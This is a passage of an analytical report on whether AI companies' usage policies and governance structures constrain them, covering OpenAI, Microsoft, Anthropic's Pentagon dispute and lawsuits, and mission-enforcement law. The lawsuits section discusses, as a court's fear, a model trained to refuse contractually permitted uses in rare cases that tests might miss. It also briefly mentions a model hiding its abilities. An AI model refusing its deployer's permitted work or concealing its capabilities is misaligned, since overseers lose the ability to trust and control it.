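Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its models for "military and warfare". The rule applied to customers, but it also limited OpenAI, which could hardly sell to an army that its terms excluded. OpenAI replaced the rule with a broader instruction not to harm people, and kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. The Intercept noticed the change and reported it two days later.

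OpenAI said that it wanted rules people could remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It gave the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect widely used software from hackers. The old ban made such work awkward, but OpenAI could have written an exception for cybersecurity. Deleting the whole phrase also opened the way to work much closer to combat.

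OpenAI soon took on military work. In December 2024, it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve systems that defend American forces against drones. In June 2025, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for administrative work and for "warfighting". Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that in August 2026 ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. The deletion did OpenAI little harm beyond some bad press. This is a plain case of revision, in which the company changed an exact limit before the work that would have broken it became public.

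### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit hadn't asked Microsoft to waive the rule.

Microsoft had already looked into its Israeli contracts, and in May it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the August reports, it ordered another review with the help of an outside law firm. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's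 defence ministry.

The reviewers didn't open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They relied on Microsoft's business records, which supported parts of the journalists' account. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Without the reporters' sources, Microsoft probably wouldn't have enforced the rule.

The rule still gave Microsoft a contractual reason to switch the services off. The Guardian and its partners later reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from cutting off Israeli agencies, even for breaching the companies' standard terms. If so, Google would have found it much harder to do what Microsoft did.

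Microsoft lost part of one customer's business and kept the rest, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. Employees had protested for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them, some for occupying Smith's office a month before his announcement. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Azure within days of the first article, so the limit may not have stopped the surveillance.

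### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to run on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The usage policy for this military work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

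In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In evidence for its later lawsuit, it added that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Few companies have linked a refusal to their mission so directly, although a company in court has an incentive to present its motives as principled.

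Anthropic knew roughly what would happen if it refused. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain risk designation is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

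The agreement directly at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a court blocked many of the penalties in March. The government also pointed out that investors' valuation of the company had since risen. But Anthropic did lose its military business. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified work off Claude by October.

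This is the costliest refusal in the four companies' histories, so it is the best candidate for a case where a written policy constrained a company. But the negotiations suggest that the text wasn't enough by itself. All the restrictions were in the same policy, and Anthropic gave up most of them, keeping the two that Amodei cared about enough to discuss in a long essay that January. In the same month as the refusal, it also dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally. The contract did mean that the Pentagon had to ask for the limits to be removed. If Anthropic had sold Claude without limits in 2024, Amodei would have had to demand new restrictions from a customer that already had full use of it.

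The limits may also have been more flexible than they sounded. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if the military called for permission when it needed one. Anthropic's critics took this as a demand to approve operations, but it could equally have been an attempt to make the bans more workable.

### OpenAI's answer to the same demand

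Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI said the deal included similar red lines, including bans on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

The difference was who would define the limits. OpenAI's published contract language allowed all lawful purposes but barred the military from letting OpenAI's models independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so it could loosen that limit without OpenAI's consent. Within days, after heavy criticism, Altman admitted the deal had looked rushed, and OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

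In a memo to staff, Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI argued that its technical controls and its own staff's involvement would protect the red lines better than contract terms alone. Outsiders can't check either claim because the work is classified.

### The government's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In his view, the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not unelected technology executives. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes the same case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that officials who answer to the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends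 sabotage.

The Pentagon had in mind a question Anthropic asked after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which it supplied Claude, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called the question routine. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael said on a podcast that the question made him wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up" during the next operation and left soldiers at risk. The Pentagon had no alternative supplier ready.

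This argument has considerable merit. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a company that refused to let its AI help defend Taiwan, though the principle would be the same. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves in place the limits Congress and the courts have set.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell its product for one use doesn't stop the government from buying from someone else, which the government did within hours. The argument about elected officials is therefore a much better reason to switch suppliers than to forbid an aircraft maker to use Claude for its payroll.

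A requirement that uses be "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds when the law is old. An American agency can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. Officials once lacked the time to read millions of these records, but an AI system could use them to profile every person in a city. Congress could forbid that, and until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles. It is fair to ask whether a private company should be that obstacle, but the executive branch, whose lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, is only one elected part of the government, and Congress is another.

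### The lawsuits

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and on 9 March the company challenged them in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation arbitrary and beyond Hegseth's powers. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was using it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

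The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, 2–1. The majority held that it was reasonable to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon believed the contract allowed, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

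That fear concerns a limit trained into the model rather than one written into the contract. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it, but it trains the next one. If it used its model specification to train Claude to refuse to help with mass surveillance, Claude might refuse even if the contract allowed it. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests wouldn't catch such a change. The tests could still miss a model that refused only in rare circumstances.

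Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent reported that seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words point to different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The designation that Katsas upheld remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

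If the ruling stands, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon could lose far more than one contract. In the reputation model, that risk raises G, what a company gains by abandoning its promise. Some companies will respond by never writing down a limit that the Pentagon might dislike.

### Why the companies acted differently

| Decision | Limit in force | Staff pressure | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
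| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | None | Mass petition, about a dozen resignations | Small contract, hopes of $250 million a year |
| OpenAI deletes its ban, 2024 | All military use | No public protest | Future defence contracts |
| Google deletes its limits, 2025 | Weapons and some surveillance | Protests, about 50 people fired | A share of contracts worth billions |
| Microsoft cuts off services, 2025 | Mass surveillance of civilians | Protests, several people fired | Part of one customer's business |
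| Anthropic refuses, 2026 | Two military uses | Support from staff at OpenAI and Google | $200 million agreement, billions threatened |

Precise wording didn't keep a limit in place. OpenAI's ban was the easiest to understand, and OpenAI deleted it before announcing any defence work. Google's principles were worded loosely enough that the company kept them for almost seven years while signing large defence contracts. Precise wording did make the change easier to see, because OpenAI couldn't plausibly work with the Pentagon without removing a ban on "military and warfare".

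The amount of money at stake doesn't predict which company kept its limits either. Anthropic faced the largest threatened loss and refused, while OpenAI gave up its ban when nobody was publicly threatening it. Anthropic may have expected to lose more by yielding, if researchers who had joined for its mission left or customers stopped trusting it. The $200 million agreement was small for a company with billions in revenue, and Amodei may have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing about his other threats.

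Staff pressure worked at Google in 2018 but failed in 2024, after competition in AI had intensified and Google had become more willing to fire protesters. Microsoft employees kept raising the issue, but the company acted only after journalists produced evidence it couldn't dismiss. But Lin found that the government punished Anthropic largely because their argument had become public, so the company might have lost only the contract if it had refused more quietly.

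The leaders' own views fit the outcomes best. Amodei had written about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Hassabis and Manyika had come to see defence work as necessary for democracies. But this explanation is easy to overrate, because outsiders learn what executives believe mainly from their actions and later justifications. Amodei's January essay is better evidence than most, though he published it after the negotiations had begun.

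Five decisions by four companies aren't enough to separate these causes, because the wording, staff, money, leaders and press coverage all differed at once. They can still disprove sweeping claims. Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies always put money first, and OpenAI's deletion shows that even a clear ban can be removed. But the table can't be used to estimate how often companies refuse military work or drop their bans, because it leaves out any company that quietly turned down an army. It also leaves out customers that broke the rules without being found out, and Unit 8200 would have been one of them if Microsoft had stopped at its May review.

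## Corporate structures and lawsuits meant to enforce a mission

If a company's conduct depends largely on its leaders' views, it matters who can replace those leaders. In an ordinary company, shareholders have that power, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave much of it to people whose job is to put the mission ahead of investors' interests. When those people fail to do so, someone may be able to take the company to court, though the law gives few people that right.

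### OpenAI's nonprofit and the company beneath it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Nonprofits can't sell shares, and their directors often choose their own successors. When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit company in 2019 and kept it under the nonprofit board's control. Investors could share in the company's profits but had no vote on who ran it, and the directors' duty was to the mission.

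OpenAI also capped what investors could earn, originally at 100 times their investment. Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of the profits. If the company eventually paid out $200 billion, 1% would be $2 billion, but the investor would get only $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the rest. Outsiders couldn't tell how large the cap later became, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

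In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company in exchange for shares, which would fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise more money. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that OpenAI's origins as a regulated nonprofit made it hard to remove the nonprofit from control.

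In October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised conversion that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Fried and Reiter explain that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors and can veto major transactions. The foundation also received a 26% stake, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

OpenAI no longer caps investors' profits. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received little until investors reached their limits, and everything after that. It now owns about a quarter of the company, however well the company does. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the nonprofit will probably be better off than under the caps, but if AGI makes OpenAI extremely rich, investors will keep most of the money that the caps would have sent to the nonprofit.

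### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board has once openly used its greatest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and investors had no say in it. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day.

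Microsoft then offered to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

The board gave in because the company it controlled would have been worth very little without its staff, though no one had legally overruled the board. Many employees were also about to sell shares, which is why the episode is a leading example of amoral drift.

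The dismissal is less clearly a test of whether guardians can enforce a safety mission. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted partly for safety reasons. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts can overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later gave a similar explanation.

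At the time, however, the directors gave staff almost no explanation. Employees could not judge from the phrase "not consistently candid" whether losing their chief executive, and perhaps their shares, was worth it. Some of the 700 might have hesitated if the directors had been able to point to a published commitment and evidence that Altman had broken it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock that Anthropic created when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

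| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

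The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders can decide that vote by themselves. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust fills the other four. A director backed by the founders or the trust would win even if every public shareholder voted against that director.

The trustees' power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company against it, but to stop the release they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to overrule or replace the chief executive. The model might already be on sale by then. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's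 corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The trust hasn't always had the board majority it is entitled to. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the founders and investors could outvote the trust's directors for more than four months. The trust lost its majority because of this vacancy, and the trustees could have restored it by appointing one person.

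The trustees also do not seem to be specialists in AI risk. Of the four serving at the time of the share sale, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, and the other two are known for their work in central banking and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, may be very good at asking whether executives have considered a risk, but he will depend on others to tell him whether a model is hiding its abilities.

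Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, after giving advance notice to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The trust was meant to make the board independent of investors, but its control of the board has also allowed a founder to serve on this committee.

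The founders' power can end before that of the trust, whose share has no expiry date. The founders' special share disappears once its holding company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down any attempt to take over the board.

### Alphabet and xAI

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has nobody charged with guarding a mission. It is an ordinary Delaware corporation, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They could put humanity first, within the wide latitude that courts give directors, but DeepMind's mission statement gives nobody a right to make them do so. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would make it more independent of Google, and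 that Google had turned them down.

Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation, so its legal form included a public purpose. xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing the change, as CNBC found from Nevada's records in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public purpose. In February 2026, his rocket company SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, bought xAI.

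Nobody outside xAI had the power to stop it from dropping its benefit corporation status, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year. The people who control a company's shares can end its benefit status whenever they want, unless the company has given someone else a veto.

### When guardians do too much

People usually worry that guardians will give way to investors and employees, but Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. A company can't tie a guardian's pay to the benefit to humanity, as it can tie a manager's pay to profits, because nobody can measure that benefit. Investors can't dismiss fully protected guardians either. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", meaning representatives who answer to no one. They may follow their own reading of the mission and harm both investors and the mission.

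The only earlier example Fried and Reiter found is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 directors to protect the social mission and the brand. Nine of the directors, and the successors they chose, could be removed only if a majority of the nine requested it. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

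This arrangement worked without open conflict for about two decades. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would violate the mission. If the board's account is right, the mission clearly constrained the company by changing its plan.

In July 2021, the directors decided to stop selling Ben & Jerry's in the Israeli-occupied territories, and the company announced that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and the two sides went to court. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

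They also argue that the directors had gone beyond their mission, which covered matters such as sustainability and growth hormones in milk and was, in its own words, "nonpartisan". The two sides disagreed about what the mission covered even though the founding documents listed 11 priorities, far more detail than any AI company's purpose clause provides.

The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever lost billions in market value during the dispute, and its chief executive resigned, but many shareholders also disliked its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in that period. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

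The mission was also harmed because Unilever controlled enough of the business to bypass the directors. Similarly, OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman but couldn't run a laboratory without its staff. In both cases, the guardians had strong formal rights but too little practical power to carry out their decision. A guardian might do better with a smaller power, such as the right to delay a release for 60 days and publish the reasons, than with a choice between staying quiet and dismissing the chief executive.

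Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust and remove its directors. They expect this power, which they call a "kill switch", to discourage trustees from overreaching, but accept that it also makes them more likely to do too little. The charter that applied before the share sale doesn't include the kill switch, as loops found, so it was presumably in the trust's agreement, which was still secret in early October.

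They wrote in May 2026, before the founders received their special share. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the switch now mainly protects the founders, rather than outside investors, from the guardians. A trust that wanted to stop Dario Amodei from releasing a model would have to consider whether he could persuade six colleagues and a workforce that had just become rich from the company's shares to overrule it.

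### When guardians do too little

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Lévesque takes the more common view that financial pressure overrides a company's mission, whatever its corporate structure. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising money.

OpenAI's history supports much of this. It added a for-profit arm when donations ran short, then removed the caps on investors' profits when investors wanted ordinary shares. Comparing companies' policies on military work also supports it. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, while a nonprofit controlled it, and Google, which had no separate body to protect its mission, deleted its own limits a year later.

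Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is some evidence that the trust constrains the company, but not strong evidence, because Amodei's own views would probably have led him to the same decision without trustees. That same month, the trust didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training, although trustees who accepted the company's argument about competitors may have thought that dropping it served humanity.

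Lévesque (2026) stated the finding more narrowly in *Coming Soon*, which announced the report: "corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to walk the walk". The Pentagon dispute does not contradict that claim, because a company can act on its principles even if its structure doesn't force it to.

Lévesque expected share sales to increase the pressure. Anthropic's sale gave investors almost no power over the company, but it still raised about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

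Each of Anthropic's founders owned about 240 million ordinary shares when the company filed in October, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still keep billions of dollars' worth. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due in the first twelve months. A director who wanted to hold back a model for a year would have to explain how the company would pay for these commitments.

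This kind of pressure doesn't depend on shareholders' votes, so special classes of stock can't remove it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether Anthropic could still pause a release after missing a revenue target. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. A quarter of poor financial results would be a better test of the trust than anything so far.

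### Shareholders' right to sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its public benefit. The law expressly bars anyone else from suing on the ground that the company should have benefited them. If Anthropic released a model that put a million people out of work, they could sue under this law only if they owned enough shares.

To sue, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 2% of the company was worth $30 billion. Afterward, about 22,500 shares were enough at the closing price on 20 November. A charity concerned about AI risk could buy that many, or several small investors could combine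 their holdings.

Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Suppose Anthropic's board spent two days discussing a dangerous model, read the test results, and decided that releasing it would help humanity by keeping a careful company in the lead. A judge would almost certainly let that decision stand, even if most AI researchers thought it was wrong. The directors would be more likely to lose if they had approved the release in five minutes without reading the results.

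The duty to balance can also be used against the mission. Most people with $2 million in a company's shares bought them to make money, and those who think directors are sacrificing too much profit for safety can sue under the same provision.

Delaware requires these companies to report on their public benefit only every two years and only to shareholders, unless their own rules require more. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of benefit status a "wildly successful form of ethics-washing". The criticism is fair for a company that adopts the status and does nothing else. But the status gives directors a defence if they turn down profits for the sake of the mission, which could matter when shareholders are angry, though it does much less to make directors put the mission first.

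### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general have more power over charities. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose. If they don't, the state can object on the public's behalf, because a charity has no owners to do so. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Delaware and California used this power to win 20 concessions from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose its conversion.

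The group considers the most important concession to be a rule that OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety and security. Suppose releasing a model now would earn $5 billion more than releasing it in three months, but the results of its safety tests are unclear. Anthropic's directors may weigh the $5 billion against the risk, while OpenAI's directors, as Fried and Reiter read the rule, aren't supposed to count it at all. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block the company's actions in this area.

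These terms are much more exact than "benefit all of humanity", but they don't cover every conflict with the mission. A plan to automate millions of jobs might conflict with the mission without being a matter of safety or security, and then the directors could weigh shareholders' profits in the usual way. The foundation has also appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so if it wanted to overrule the company, nearly all of its directors would be overruling a board they sit on.

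Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a mission has constrained an AI company. Outsiders usually have to guess what a company would have done without its mission, but OpenAI had published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. After the attorneys general became involved, it left the nonprofit in control. Other critics, including Musk, were also pressing OpenAI, but none of them had the states' power over a charity. The mission's wording mattered because officials could legally hold OpenAI to it.

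Not For Private Gain still regards the conversion as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but calls the final version a substantial improvement. Fried and Reiter see the preserved control as a continuing danger, because a board that investors can't remove could provoke another crisis like the one in 2023. Both may be right, since the power that lets a board stop a reckless executive also lets it make a serious mistake.

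The attorneys general have no comparable power over Anthropic or Alphabet, because neither company began as a charity. They can sue either company for breaking the law or for false advertising, but they can't require Anthropic to use its profits to benefit humanity.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as one of its founders and donors. He gave about $38 million to the nonprofit and left its board in 2018. In August 2024, he filed a federal lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain. He had started a competitor, xAI, the year before, so he also had a commercial reason to want OpenAI to lose.

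Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A recipient who accepts money for a charitable purpose may not use it for something else. The court would have had to decide whether Musk's early dealings with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust and, if so, whether they had broken it. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI answered that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit company and had left after his co-founders refused to give him control.

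Musk also claimed that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted up to $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 claim couldn't rest on a breach he had known about before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he was too late because it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide the question without a trial because it depended on disputed facts.

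On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time, so the jurors never answered the others, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

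OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that the jury had found Musk's stories untrue. That goes further than the verdict. The jurors evidently didn't accept Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged breach, but they made no finding about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or even whether a charitable trust existed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, could equally say that he would have won on the merits.

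Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge thought he would struggle, because when Musk should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. A successful appeal would most likely lead to another trial rather than an immediate ruling on the mission.

A three-year deadline for suing suits a single theft better than a gradual departure from a mission. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that investors' profits were capped. By the time OpenAI removed the caps, it could argue that the deadline had passed. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is another reason the state is a more credible enforcer than a donor. But by the time Musk's case came to trial, California had already agreed not to oppose the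 conversion.

### Claims that a company misled people

Customers and investors can sue companies for misleading them, but courts usually dismiss claims based on broad ethical statements. They call such statements puffery, meaning talk so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2017, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected such a claim against Hewlett-Packard. Shareholders had sued because the company promoted its code of ethics and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, then broke it. The court held that the code was aspirational and didn't promise that everyone would obey it.

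A shareholder who complained that an AI company hadn't benefited humanity would probably get the same answer. Specific claims carry more legal risk. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a federal judge let shareholders sue over what the company had said about its safety record, including its injury rates. An AI company would be fairly safe from such a lawsuit if it said "safety is at the heart of our work", but not if it said "we tested this model for three months" after testing it for one.

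Consumer law makes a similar distinction. In 2002, California's highest court allowed a campaigner, Marc Kasky, to sue Nike over its statements about wages and working conditions in its factories. The statements were specific enough to be true or false. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. In 2004, voters limited such private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property, so a campaigner like Kasky could no longer bring one. The state's Attorney General still can, and has sued OpenAI under the same unfair competition law over the company's claims about safeguards.

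Securities law is also a poor substitute for a mission because it compensates investors, not the public. Shareholders normally have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If a company secretly skipped its safety tests and its shares rose because it beat a rival to market, shareholders would have no loss to claim until something went wrong.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale describes how the company's trust works and who chooses its directors. Investors can sue over false statements of fact in the prospectus in a way that readers of a mission statement can't. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to make sure those descriptions are accurate, and just as good a reason to advise against adding a promise such as "we will never release a model that our trustees oppose".
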